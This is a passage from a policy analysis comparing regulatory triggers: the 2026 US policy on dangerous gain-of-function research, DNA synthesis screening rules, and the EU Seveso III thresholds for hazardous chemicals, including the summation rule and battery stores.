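| Select agent list | Not covered | Not covered |
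| 2012 policy | Not covered, because the virus is unlisted | Not covered, because the fungus is unlisted |
| 2017 framework | Reviewed if the result would likely be highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans | Almost certainly not covered |
| 2026 policy | Meets outcome 5; banned if the consequences could be significant | Meets outcome 3; banned if the consequences could be significant |

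Under the 2026 policy, both teams can quickly identify the outcome, but whether their projects are eligible then depends on the consequences. If the new host is human and the virus could spread widely, the first project is clearly ineligible. If the team is adapting the virus to mice to test a vaccine, the project still changes the host range but may pose little danger to society. For the fungus, reviewers would need to know whether resistant strains are already common in hospitals and whether other medicines still work.

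### Who applies the test

Under the policy, the lead researcher makes the first judgement. Before applying for federal money, the researcher must attest in writing whether the project meets either definition. The institution must confirm that someone has evaluated the proposal and that the attestation is correct. A designated official certifies that the application is truthful.

If the project may fall into either category, the researcher prepares an initial risk-benefit analysis with an institutional committee of at least five people with relevant scientific expertise. If the agency is still interested in funding the project, the researcher and committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan has to show how the team will change the experiment to avoid producing a prohibited outcome, so a plan for doing prohibited research safely does not qualify.

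A single federal review body then examines the proposal, ideally within 90 days, or 30 days for some emergencies and national security projects. Its members include officials and experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The policy calls it an independent third-party body, but the funding agencies set it up, and it only advises the agency, which makes the decision. The body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. More openness would help researchers learn how officials interpret the test. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the health department did not always share key information about its earlier risk reviews.

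Projects that researchers declare harmless don't go to this body, but it may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. The policy sets no minimum. Even at 25%, a mistaken attestation has a 75% chance of not being audited. If auditors select each attestation independently, the chance that they pick none of five mistaken ones from the same institution is about 24% (0.75⁵). An audit also helps only if the auditors can recognise what the researcher missed.

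If a funded project unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the lead researcher must stop work immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If the research is not recognised and reported, both the researcher and the institution can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Funding agreements must also state that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions, which exposes institutions to claims under the federal law against defrauding the government.

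Researchers with a borderline project can declare it and face delay and possible rejection, or call it harmless and risk a five-year ban if an auditor disagrees. They can avoid both by dropping the topic, so a vague trigger can discourage safe research even if no one rejects a proposal.

The policy covers only part of the private sector. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report relevant projects that others fund, but the policy only encourages institutions without such money to adopt similar oversight. According to its drafters, stopping all such research would require further legislation. The prohibition also excludes purely computational work, including designing new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent.

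### Objections, and the case for a broad definition

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) excerpts a Science article in which Lipsitch warned that officials could implement the new policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". His objection carries weight because he has long wanted stricter controls and had praised the 2024 policy for being specific. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further, saying she thought the new policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general.

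The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argued that the policy would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. ASM also called the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous, a criticism supported by the policy's lack of a definition for "substantial risk."

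Godbold and colleagues cite reports that NIH-funded researchers and NIH's own policy office have struggled to apply the executive order's criteria consistently. NIH suspended tuberculosis projects, among others, in 2025. Scientists have good reason to study how tuberculosis resists drugs, since resistant strains already infect patients, but conferring resistance is one of the seven outcomes. Godbold and colleagues put "dangerous" in quotation marks when they discuss experiments on tuberculosis genes, and they consider the reasons for such work rational.

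Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, defends the policy's broad wording. He argues that lists could never cover everything life sciences research might produce, so case-by-case review of the grey areas is a strength. He also thinks researchers should make the first judgement because they understand their experiments better than any government official. He dismisses ASM's complaint about breadth because most of the seven outcomes date from the Fink Report. But the 2012 policy applied those outcomes to 15 agents and sent projects to review, whereas the new policy applies them to almost any microbe and bans whatever meets the full definition.

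Godbold and colleagues found 20,099 papers that used the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract, and used software and human review to identify 145 that appeared dangerous under the seven outcomes. Of these, 59 were reviews, commentaries or policy papers, and 47 were experiments on drug resistance, many of them in fungi. The team judged 15 of the remaining 39 experimental papers to be actual dangerous gain-of-function research. Twelve of those 15 involved bacteria or viruses, and none of the twelve used an agent on the select agent list.

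A trigger based on the select agent list would therefore have missed all twelve. This supports Wain-Hobson's point, but the twelve were not necessarily serious threats. The team sorted papers by the seven outcomes, and many of the experiments might fail the further test of societal consequences. The microbes included *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of hospital infections. The search also covered only papers that used the phrase, and the team concluded that most research meeting the criteria does not use it.

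More than half of the 86 experimental papers in the wider group concerned drug resistance, as in the fungus example. Reviewers may spend much of their time on such cases, deciding whether research on an existing medical problem could make it significantly worse.

### Turning the test into fixed criteria

Delarosa and colleagues urged scientists to develop uniform criteria for societal consequences before each institution invented its own. In September 2026, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* recommended that federal agencies adopt a common framework with defined criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research. The working paper builds on RAND's earlier methods for assessing risky research, and its criteria are meant to support reviews by human experts and AI systems.

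Fixed criteria would move the trigger from what Kaplow calls a standard towards a rule. Researchers could work out whether it covers their project before applying for funding, and two agencies would be less likely to reach opposite decisions on the same proposal. But reviewers would still have to predict how an untested microbe will behave. Agencies would also need to test whether reviewers who use the framework agree more often, and whether the answers they agree on are correct.

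Official guidance could settle some of these questions, but one section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue it, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier deadline. No guidance appears to have come out by early December 2026, although an agency may have issued some with little publicity. A legal newsletter by Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, summarised the policy without mentioning any guidance.

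NIH is keeping flagged projects on hold until the guidance and the review body are both in place. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, confirmed in August that the 2025 suspensions still applied, so some projects may have been idle for about 17 months by the November deadline. Until reviewers start deciding cases, nobody can measure how many dangerous projects the new trigger catches or how many harmless ones it stops.

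### Regulating hazardous microbes in general

NIH is also reconsidering its ordinary biosafety rules, which are triggered by the technique a laboratory uses. They apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so a laboratory that grows a dangerous natural virus without altering its genes can fall outside them. According to the comparison of old and new rules by NIH (2026), a draft policy from August would instead cover laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves disease-causing microbes, genetically modified cells or organisms, toxins or prions.

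NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also asked whether Risk Groups, which rank microbes by how dangerous they are, remain a useful starting point when researchers modify the microbe. The consultation closed on 19 October. The draft would apply to all such research at any institution with NIH funding, whoever paid for the project, but it would still not cover institutions without NIH funding.

Canada and Britain regulate hazardous pathogens in general, whether the work is publicly or privately funded. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act combines a list with a functional test. Its schedules name many pathogens, but the Act also covers an unlisted microbe if it is dangerous enough to meet the legal definition of Risk Group 2, 3 or 4. A laboratory generally needs a licence to work with either. Canada also keeps a shorter list of agents that pose a particular security risk, and people who handle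 those need a security clearance.

British employers must assess the risk from any microbe that could harm human health. An official list sorts known pathogens into hazard groups, and employers must classify any pathogen that isn't on it. Separate rules require laboratories to assess genetically modified microbes and, for all but the least risky work, to notify the regulator before starting. The most dangerous classes of work need the regulator's consent.

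Canada and Britain use lists to save time on familiar microbes, but they do not assume that an unlisted microbe is safe. A laboratory in either country that places a microbe in a higher risk category must usually take stricter precautions, whereas an American researcher who decides that a project meets the 2026 definition loses any chance of federal funding for it. American researchers therefore have a stronger reason to conclude that their work falls just short of the definition.

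## Whether danger can be read from a DNA sequence

Reviewers applying the July 2026 research policy have to predict how a microbe will behave before anyone makes it. This would be much easier if they could predict its behavior from its genome, its complete set of genetic instructions. Scientists write a genome as a string of letters, one for each chemical unit of DNA or RNA, and software can compare such strings in seconds. If software could also identify dangerous strings, regulators would have a function-based trigger as quick to check as a list.

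In 2006 the government's biosecurity advisory board wanted experts to determine whether predicted properties, such as virulence, could replace the select agent list. Companies were by then making DNA to order, and a team had built poliovirus chemically in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). A person might therefore obtain a pathogen without handling a sample of it. A committee of scientists answered the board's question in the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010).

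### Classification and prediction

The committee found that the board had combined two tasks, classification and prediction. Classification means deciding whether a new sequence belongs to a group of known ones, for example whether it is close enough to a listed virus to carry that virus's name. Prediction means working out what the sequence would do. The committee concluded that biologists could already classify sequences but could not predict what they would do.

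Classification still requires officials to decide how much of an agent's genome must be present to count as the agent and not just a fragment, and how similar each part must be to the listed version. For each agent, the committee proposed a minimal list of the parts that must be present and a profile of each part, built from known examples of the agent and from its closest unlisted relatives. Researchers could then test the system on genomes they had already identified.

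A match of this kind shows what a sequence is related to. It indicates danger only because experts have already studied the listed relative, so ancestry is a proxy for function. The proxy is often good, but the committee noted that in many species only some strains cause disease.

The committee recommended that officials define each listed agent clearly enough for a DNA company to determine a sequence's legal status from the sequence alone. The definitions should also cover modified versions and hybrids that experts reasonably believed would act like the listed agent. CDC did something similar for one pair of viruses 11 years later, when it listed the SARS chimeras.

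### Why the committee ruled out prediction

Part of the difficulty is that "select agent" is a legal status, and some of the reasons for granting it are not biological. For instance, nobody could tell from a virus's genome whether hospitals have a vaccine against it.

The larger problem is that the properties regulators care about most, such as the ability to cause disease or spread between hosts, depend on the host and environment as well as the microbe. To predict them reliably, scientists would need to understand in detail how all three interact, up to the level of whole populations and ecosystems. The properties also vary by degree and do not rise together, so a highly virulent microbe may spread poorly between people. Even with a perfect forecast, officials would have to decide how much of each property was too much.

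The committee concluded that, for the foreseeable future, the only reliable predictor of an agent's hazard would be "actual experience with that agent". This conclusion concerns the certainty that regulation needs, so experts could still find a sequence suspicious. But it creates a problem for function-based triggers, because a regulator who waits for experience with a new pathogen must wait for an outbreak or for someone to make the pathogen and test it, and that test may be an experiment that the July 2026 policy prohibits.

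The committee thought biologists might need decades, and possibly more than a century, to learn to predict pathogenicity from a genome. It also opposed any special programme to speed this up, because a tool that accurately predicted how dangerous a sequence was could help someone design a dangerous one. It advised officials to follow progress in general biology and reconsider if prediction became feasible.

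The government did later fund research on a narrower problem. In 2017 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began a programme called Fun GCAT to develop tools that screen sequences by function. Researchers sorted genes already known to contribute to disease by what they do, such as helping a microbe evade the immune system, and built software that assigns new sequences to those categories. This kind of software can flag a harmful gene from an unlisted microbe and pass over a harmless gene from a listed one, which is not possible by comparing names alone.

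This was an advance, but the categories come from genes that someone has already studied. The software therefore extends classification from organisms to functions but does not forecast how dangerous a whole new pathogen would be. In March 2026, specialists had still not agreed on which functions should count, and a group of them was circulating a draft paper that proposed a standard definition of a "sequence of concern".

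### The yellow flag

The committee outlined a "yellow flag" system for sequences that belong to no listed agent but might help to create a threat. Scientists would annotate these sequences in a central database as experiments revealed what their genes do. Reviewers would assess this evidence and put a yellow flag on any sequence they judged to be of concern.

The flag would be guidance and would not bring a sequence under the select agent rules, so curators could change flags as evidence arrived without waiting for a formal revision of the list. *Double-Edged DNA*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues for governing DNA synthesis through voluntary guidelines because regulations are slow to write and hard to change.

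A hypothetical example shows why a mild consequence suits an uncertain test. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 DNA orders are dangerous, and a test classifies 99% of dangerous orders and 99% of harmless orders correctly. It would flag about 10 dangerous orders and about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99% of the flags would be false alarms. Phoning every flagged customer would mean about 1,000 unnecessary calls, while refusing every flagged order would leave about 1,000 legitimate customers without their DNA.

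The committee proposed the yellow flag for consideration but did not recommend it, because it had not studied the costs or the effects on research. It also acknowledged that a shared catalogue of worrying sequences could in theory help someone with bad intentions, but considered this a much smaller risk than predictive software would pose, since the catalogue would draw on published knowledge.

### How companies screen DNA orders

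DNA companies already treat a match as a reason to ask questions. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a synthesis company, writes that his company checks each order for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other biological risks. If it finds one, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

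Federal health department guidance, summarised on ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening* page, also recommends that companies and customers keep records of who receives sequences of concern. It recommends similar checks by manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

Most screening software compares DNA orders with databases of known threats. This matching relies on a link between ancestry and function, which AI-designed proteins weaken. Companies can update their software in response, as they did before *Science* published a study of the problem in October 2025, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The study did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous.

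### From listed agents to harmful functions

The first federal guidance on which DNA sequences companies should look for was based on a list. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), published that October after a consultation that drew 22 responses, asked companies to look for sequences unique to select agents. Scientists feared that sequences from other microbes might also be dangerous. The department replied that too little was known to say which ones should arouse suspicion, according to a report reposted by the blog Pandemic Information News (2010).

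In April 2024 the White House science office made it a condition of federal life sciences funding that researchers buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a sequence counted as a concern if its best match was a federally regulated agent, unless an unregulated organism had the identical sequence. The exception reduces false alarms, because related microbes share many ordinary genes. Companies could also exempt sequences that posed no known risk of disease or toxicity.

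The framework was due to widen on 13 October 2026 to sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, including those from unregulated organisms. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) described this as a shift from resemblance to function and noted, 11 days before the deadline, that the government had not issued the guidance companies needed to apply the new test. An executive order of May 2025 had required officials to revise or replace the whole framework. They replaced it on 5 November 2026, 23 days after the functional definition was due to take effect.

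| Federal rule | What companies look for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Sequences unique to select agents | Voluntary |
| 2024 framework, first stage | Best matches to regulated agents, with exceptions | Condition of federal funding |
| 2024 framework, planned for October 2026 | Also sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity | Condition of federal funding |
| November 2026 policy | Sequences identified by an official list and algorithm | Condition of federal funding, fully in force in October 2027 |

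### The November 2026 policy and the bills in Congress

The new policy makes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, responsible for defining sequences of concern. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NIST will maintain the list and the algorithm that determine which sequences count. It will also verify the screening software and test it by simulating attempts to misuse it.

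Suppliers must use verified software, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from suppliers certified under the policy.

The penalties resemble those in the July research policy, but that policy leaves the functional judgement to each lead researcher. Under the November policy, NIST makes that judgement for everyone, and a researcher only has to choose a certified supplier. In Kaplow's terms, NIST turns a standard into a rule before anyone has to apply it. But every supplier then depends on how well NIST maintains the list, and the policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding.

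Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Science.

The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Gammack complains that companies that skip screening may win the order. He has a commercial interest in rules that bind his competitors, though this also makes him well placed to see where voluntary screening fails.

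Congress could close the gap with the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), introduced in January 2026, which would direct the commerce secretary to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. The bill would also set up a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026).

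Neither bill had passed by mid-November, and both will lapse if the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for wider screening, wants the sponsors to combine the bills into one and aim to pass it early in the next Congress.

### Regulating a function that nobody can measure yet

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) advised the White House on how to enforce a screening policy. EBRC (2025) argued that officials can evaluate companies only on elements of screening that are clearly defined and measurable, and that someone has developed a way to assess. Regulators who follow this principle can act before biologists can predict a sequence's function. An inspector doesn't need to know what any particular sequence does to establish whether a supplier ran verified software, checked its customers and kept its records.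 Penalising a supplier for missing a harmful function that no scientist had documented would be much harder to justify.

A regulator can still act on uncertain cases if its actions are easy to reverse. It could require a supplier to pause a suspicious order and ask the customer about it, which would give the yellow flag some legal force without treating suspicion as proof. It could then add a sequence to the official list or remove it as laboratory evidence accumulated. This would apply the committee's point about experience, since much of the relevant experience comes from studying individual genes, which does not require making a new pathogen.

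*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends basing enforceable requirements on NIST's benchmarks for screening software. But NIST can score the software only on sequences that someone has already established to be hazardous or harmless, so a high score gives less assurance about sequences unlike any that biologists have studied. For those, a regulator has to rely more on checks of who is ordering the DNA and why, which a supplier can do without understanding the sequence.

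## The Seveso rules: hazard classes, tonnages and adding up quantities

Chemical regulators have an advantage over biosecurity officials because they can measure many of the properties that worry them. A technician can heat a liquid until its vapour ignites, or estimate the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. The European Union uses such results to decide which industrial sites need special supervision.

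The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III, sets out the trigger in its Annex I. Part 1 lists 21 hazard categories, such as flammable gases, and Part 2 names 48 substances or groups of substances. Most entries have two tonnages. A site becomes a lower-tier establishment when it reaches the smaller tonnage and an upper-tier establishment when it reaches the larger. If a substance falls under both parts, the tonnages in Part 2 usually apply.

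| Entry in Annex I | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| H1: the most acutely toxic substances | 5 | 20 |
| H2: other acutely toxic substances | 50 | 200 |
| P5a: very volatile flammable liquids, or flammable liquids kept above their boiling point | 10 | 50 |
| P5c: most other flammable liquids | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| E1: substances most harmful to aquatic life | 100 | 200 |
| Chlorine (named) | 10 | 25 |
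| Hydrogen (named) | 5 | 50 |
| Petrol, diesel and similar fuels (named) | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Methyl isocyanate (named) | none | 0.15 |

A site with 150 kilograms of methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked at Bhopal, India, in 1984, goes straight into the upper tier.

Operators must count the largest quantity that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time. Exceeding a threshold counts even if it is brief, according to the Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018), a set of legally non-binding interpretations that national experts agreed with Commission staff. One answer concerns a warehouse with 20 tonnes of H1 substances, whose operator claimed that 16 tonnes were only in transit and so exempt. Excluding them would have put the warehouse below the 5-tonne threshold. The experts counted all 20 tonnes, which makes the warehouse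 an upper-tier site.

### What each tier requires

Operators in both tiers must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. The public must be able to find out what each site does, which hazardous substances it holds and when inspectors last visited.

Upper-tier operators must also explain in a safety report what accidents could happen and how they would prevent them. They give local authorities the information needed for an emergency plan for the surrounding area, and the authorities must review and test the plan at least every three years. People who live or work nearby must receive safety instructions without having to ask. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives the standard inspection interval as 12 months for the upper tier and 36 months for the lower, although countries can set a different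 schedule after systematically appraising the hazards.

### Covering a chemical without naming it

The hazard categories are function-based triggers because they group substances by how they behave. They rely on the EU's general rules for classifying and labelling chemicals, known as CLP. For toxicity by mouth, for instance, a substance is in Category 1 if the estimated lethal dose is at most 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, in Category 2 up to 50 and in Category 3 up to 300. A company that invents a solvent has to classify it before selling it. If the solvent meets the criteria for a Seveso category, any site with enough of it falls under the directive, even if legislators don't know the solvent exists.

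For waste and other dangerous materials that CLP does not cover, Annex I requires operators to use the most similar category or named substance if the material could cause a comparable accident. Missing data can also bring a substance under the rules. A substance that is Category 3 toxic when swallowed normally stays outside the H2 entry, but it is included if neither its toxicity when inhaled nor its toxicity through the skin can be determined.

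Storage conditions also affect which limit applies. The expert group considered a site with 5,000 tonnes of o-xylene, a flammable solvent, at ordinary temperature, 10 tonnes under raised pressure and temperature, and 5 tonnes in use above its boiling point. It advised treating these as three different substances. Under the annex, the 5,000 tonnes at ordinary temperature make the site lower-tier. If the strictest heading applied to all of the solvent, the site would hold about 100 times the upper-tier limit of 50 tonnes.

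Small differences in test results can still change a substance's class. *The Seveso II experience in the application of generic substance criteria* (Wood, 2009) gives the example of pentane, which boils at 35 °C in some tests and 36 °C in others. The boundary between two classes of flammable liquid is 35 °C, so a difference of one degree raises the lower-tier threshold from 10 tonnes to 5,000, even though the hazard does not fall 500-fold.

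### The summation rule

A warehouse may hold dozens of chemicals, each just under its own threshold. The summation rule deals with this diffuse hazard by expressing each quantity as a share of its threshold and adding the shares:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity of a substance on the site and Q is its threshold. The operator calculates the sum once with the lower-tier thresholds and once with the upper-tier ones. The directive applies at a tier if the total for that tier reaches 1.

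Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of an H2 toxic substance. Neither reaches its lower-tier threshold.

| | Chlorine | H2 substance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | 6/10 = 0.60 | 30/50 = 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Upper tier | 6/25 = 0.24 | 30/200 = 0.15 | 0.39 |

The site is lower-tier, although neither substance would qualify alone.

Operators repeat the calculation for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the rules apply if any of the three totals reaches 1. A substance with several hazards can count toward more than one total. Chlorine is also very toxic to aquatic life, so the 6 tonnes add 0.6 to the site's environmental total.

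Operators never add the three totals together. A site with 45 tonnes of an H2 substance, 45 tonnes of an oxidising gas (which has thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes) and 90 tonnes of an E1 pollutant could have three totals of 0.9 and stay outside the directive. Keeping the totals separate makes some sense because poisoning people nearby and polluting a river are different kinds of harm, but one fire could release all three substances. The sums also omit Section O of the annex, which covers substances that react dangerously with water, unless the substance also belongs to one of the other groups.

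The rule adds up quantities only within a single establishment. Two neighbouring warehouses with different operators, each with a total of 0.6, are both below the threshold of 1. If one company ran them as a single establishment, the total would be 1.2.

For dioxins, the poisons released at Seveso, the annex multiplies the weight of each compound by a factor for its toxicity relative to TCDD, the most notorious dioxin, before adding up the quantities. Ten kilograms of a compound with a factor of 0.1 count as one kilogram of TCDD, which is enough to make a site upper-tier.

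### The 2% rule

Operators may ignore a quantity of up to 2% of the relevant threshold if it is stored where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. For an H2 substance at the lower tier, that is one tonne. A site with a lower-tier health total of 0.99 could therefore add an isolated one-tonne store and remain below the threshold of 1, although counting that store would bring the total to 1.01.

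The expert group lets operators apply this rule to an isolated store even if the site has more of the same substance elsewhere. Read literally, the rule would let an operator leave out sixty isolated one-tonne stores, whereas a single 60-tonne store would bring the site under the Seveso rules. The isolation requirement limits the danger, because if an accident really cannot spread from one store to the next, the worst single release is one tonne. Inspectors then have to check that the stores are as isolated as the operator claims.

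The rule affects only whether the site qualifies and at which tier. An upper-tier operator must still mention these small quantities in the safety report and explain why they do not pose a major-accident hazard.

### From 180 names to hazard classes

Public reaction to the 1976 accident led to the first Seveso law, Directive 82/501/EEC, in 1982 (Eunews, 2026). The directive covered sites mainly through a list of 180 named substances, with a few general categories.

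Everyone could see which substances were on the list, but keeping it accurate was scientifically difficult and politically contentious. Governments usually bore the cost, and the reasons for including a substance were often unclear. A 1986 review by Hervé-Bazin, of the French institute for workplace safety, recommended general criteria instead of a list, but warned that they would never be entirely satisfactory. Seveso II, adopted in 1996, made hazard categories the main trigger and cut the named list to about 50 entries.

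According to Wood, who worked at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, this meant that a substance could no longer escape coverage just because it had a clean accident record. The directive also kept up with science, since reclassifying a chemical changed its status under Seveso without new legislation. Disputes about a substance mostly moved to the technical bodies that classify chemicals, which debated its properties and gave less weight to the economic importance of the industry using it.

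Automatic updating could also bring in sites that nobody had meant to cover. When the EU moved chromium trioxide from "toxic" to "very toxic", its lower-tier threshold fell from 50 tonnes to 5. Some industry representatives argued that the change would bring in many electroplating works that posed no major hazard. Even if they were right, nobody could exempt the substance without amending the directive. National authorities could accept a shorter safety report from an upper-tier site if a substance there could not cause a major accident, but they had done so only 12 times by 2009.

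Two explosions then exposed gaps in the hazard categories. In one, a fireworks depot blew up in Enschede, in the Netherlands, in May 2000. Experts concluded that the general chemical classes did not properly describe how explosives behave in storage and transport. The 2003 amendment brought in the United Nations transport classes for explosives, which experts had based on a wider range of conditions. It also required operators to count a firework's full weight if they did not know how much explosive it contained.

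The second explosion, in September 2001, destroyed a fertiliser plant in Toulouse, France. Ammonium nitrate, the chemical involved, was already on the named list, but its entries did not cover every dangerous composition. The 2003 amendment replaced two entries for the chemical with four. Under the present annex, some ammonium nitrate fertilisers qualify at 5,000 tonnes, while rejected material, the kind that exploded at Toulouse, qualifies at 10 tonnes. The drafters had to add details of composition and test results because the chemical's name alone was a poor guide to the danger.

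The 2012 directive responded to the EU's adoption of a United Nations system for classifying chemicals, whose classes did not match the old ones. A substance with a lethal oral dose of 250 milligrams per kilogram had been classed as "harmful" and fell outside Seveso, but the new system puts it in Category 3. Wood warned that copying the new classes into the directive would make it cover more substances. The drafters avoided much of this by excluding from H2 most substances that are in Category 3 only because they are toxic when swallowed or absorbed through the skin. Legislators have to revise a function-based trigger that relies on another law's tests when those tests change.

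Wood found that Europe was the only region that used general criteria to identify sites with toxic hazards, while nearly all other OECD countries, including the United States, relied on named substances.

### Where the tonnages came from

The Commission hired consultants in the 1980s to give the thresholds a scientific basis. One of them, V. C. Marshall, defined a threshold as the mass at which a substance becomes able to cause a major accident. He worked from records of past accidents and measures of each hazard's severity. Most of the tonnages for flammable and explosive categories come from his recommendations.

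Thresholds for toxic substances were much harder to set. The harm from a leak depends on how concentrated the gas is, how long people breathe it, the weather and the terrain. A second consultant, Bello, observed in 1989 that calculating a critical mass required sophisticated simulations, whose results changed with the scenario as well as the substance. Wood found "no clear explanation" for the toxic thresholds. She thinks they most likely came from cautious expert judgement about an average minimum for several important substances, perhaps influenced by past accidents or the size of standard containers.

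Officials then adjusted individual substances for reasons that were only partly technical. Wood compares their tonnages under Seveso II with those that their hazard class would have given them:

| Substance | Tonnages from hazard class (lower/upper) | Tonnages adopted (lower/upper) | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 50/200 | 10/25 | Accident history |
| Methyl isocyanate | 5/20 | none/0.15 | Bhopal |
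| Methanol | 50/200 | 500/5,000 | Pragmatic |
| Ethylene oxide | 10/50 | 5/50 | Political |
| Liquefied petroleum gas | 10/50 | 50/200 | To avoid covering too many sites |

Officials had planned a higher threshold for liquefied petroleum gas and natural gas, but extended it to other liquefied flammable gases so that sites using them would not be disadvantaged. Motor fuel got a high threshold partly because the ordinary one could have brought petrol stations across Europe under the rules.

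These choices affect the summation rule because each share depends on a threshold. With chlorine at its class threshold of 50 tonnes, the site in the worked example would score 0.12 + 0.60 = 0.72 and fall outside the directive. Adding the shares also assumes that half a threshold of one substance is about as dangerous as half a threshold of another, which nobody has shown for the toxic classes. The total is a consistent way to rank sites, but a site at 1.2 is not necessarily more dangerous than one at 0.9.

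Wood noted that hardly anyone had challenged the general thresholds in the first decade of Seveso II. This suggests governments and companies found them workable, but it is weaker evidence that the figures were right, because a threshold that was too high would mainly have affected neighbours who did not know the site existed.

### Lithium-ion battery stores

The Commission's 2025 report calls the safety of batteries and hydrogen, especially in warehouses and other storage, a critical concern in the move away from fossil fuels. Annex I names hydrogen, so the directive clearly applies to it above the listed tonnages. The annex has no entry for lithium-ion batteries, which can catch fire and give off toxic gas. Whether the directive covers a large store of them depends on how an authority reads it.

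On the narrowest reading, the Seveso rules do not cover batteries. CLP classifies substances and mixtures, and a battery is a manufactured article. The annex explicitly covers explosive articles such as fireworks but has no similar provision for batteries, which suggests that batteries are outside its scope.

An authority could instead look at what is inside the battery. The liquid that carries charge between the electrodes usually contains flammable solvents, most of which would fall under P5c, which has a threshold of 5,000 tonnes. If this liquid made up a tenth of a battery's weight, a site would need 50,000 tonnes of batteries to reach that threshold from the liquid alone. Other ingredients might lower that figure, depending on their classification, but this approach would miss many large stores.

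A third reading is based on what a fire would produce. The directive counts dangerous substances as present if they could foreseeably form when an operator loses control of a process, including storage. Burning lithium-ion batteries can release hydrogen fluoride, which Wood lists among typical "very toxic" substances, with thresholds of 5 and 20 tonnes. If a fire released 100 grams per kilowatt-hour of battery capacity, a figure chosen purely for illustration, a 50-megawatt-hour store could generate 5 tonnes and reach the lower tier, and a 200-megawatt-hour store could reach the upper tier.

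This third reading fits the danger best and has support in the directive's wording. But it relies on a forecast instead of a measured weight. Someone has to estimate how much gas each type of battery emits and how much of the store would burn before firefighters or fire walls stopped it, so two national authorities could reach different answers for identical warehouses.

Used batteries may be easier to cover than new ones, since the annex includes waste with a similar potential for major accidents. A recycler could then have duties that a distributor does not, even if the distributor's batteries burn just as fiercely. An explicit entry for batteries, with a threshold in tonnes or megawatt-hours, would remove the uncertainty, but it would be another named entry added because the general tests did not cover this kind of hazard.

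### How many sites, and how many accidents

The directive covered 11,059 sites in the EU's 27 countries in 2022, up from 10,836 in the same countries in 2018. About 43% were upper-tier. Germany had 34% of the total. The most common industry was power generation, supply and distribution, with 15% of sites, followed by fuel storage with 11%.

Enforcement was mixed. Inspectors visited about 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, and authorities scheduled inspections of the others based on an appraisal of their hazards. In 2022, authorities had not tested 21% of the existing emergency plans within the previous three years, which governments blamed largely on the pandemic. Between 2019 and 2022, nine countries ordered a total of 67 sites to stop operating because their safety measures were seriously deficient.

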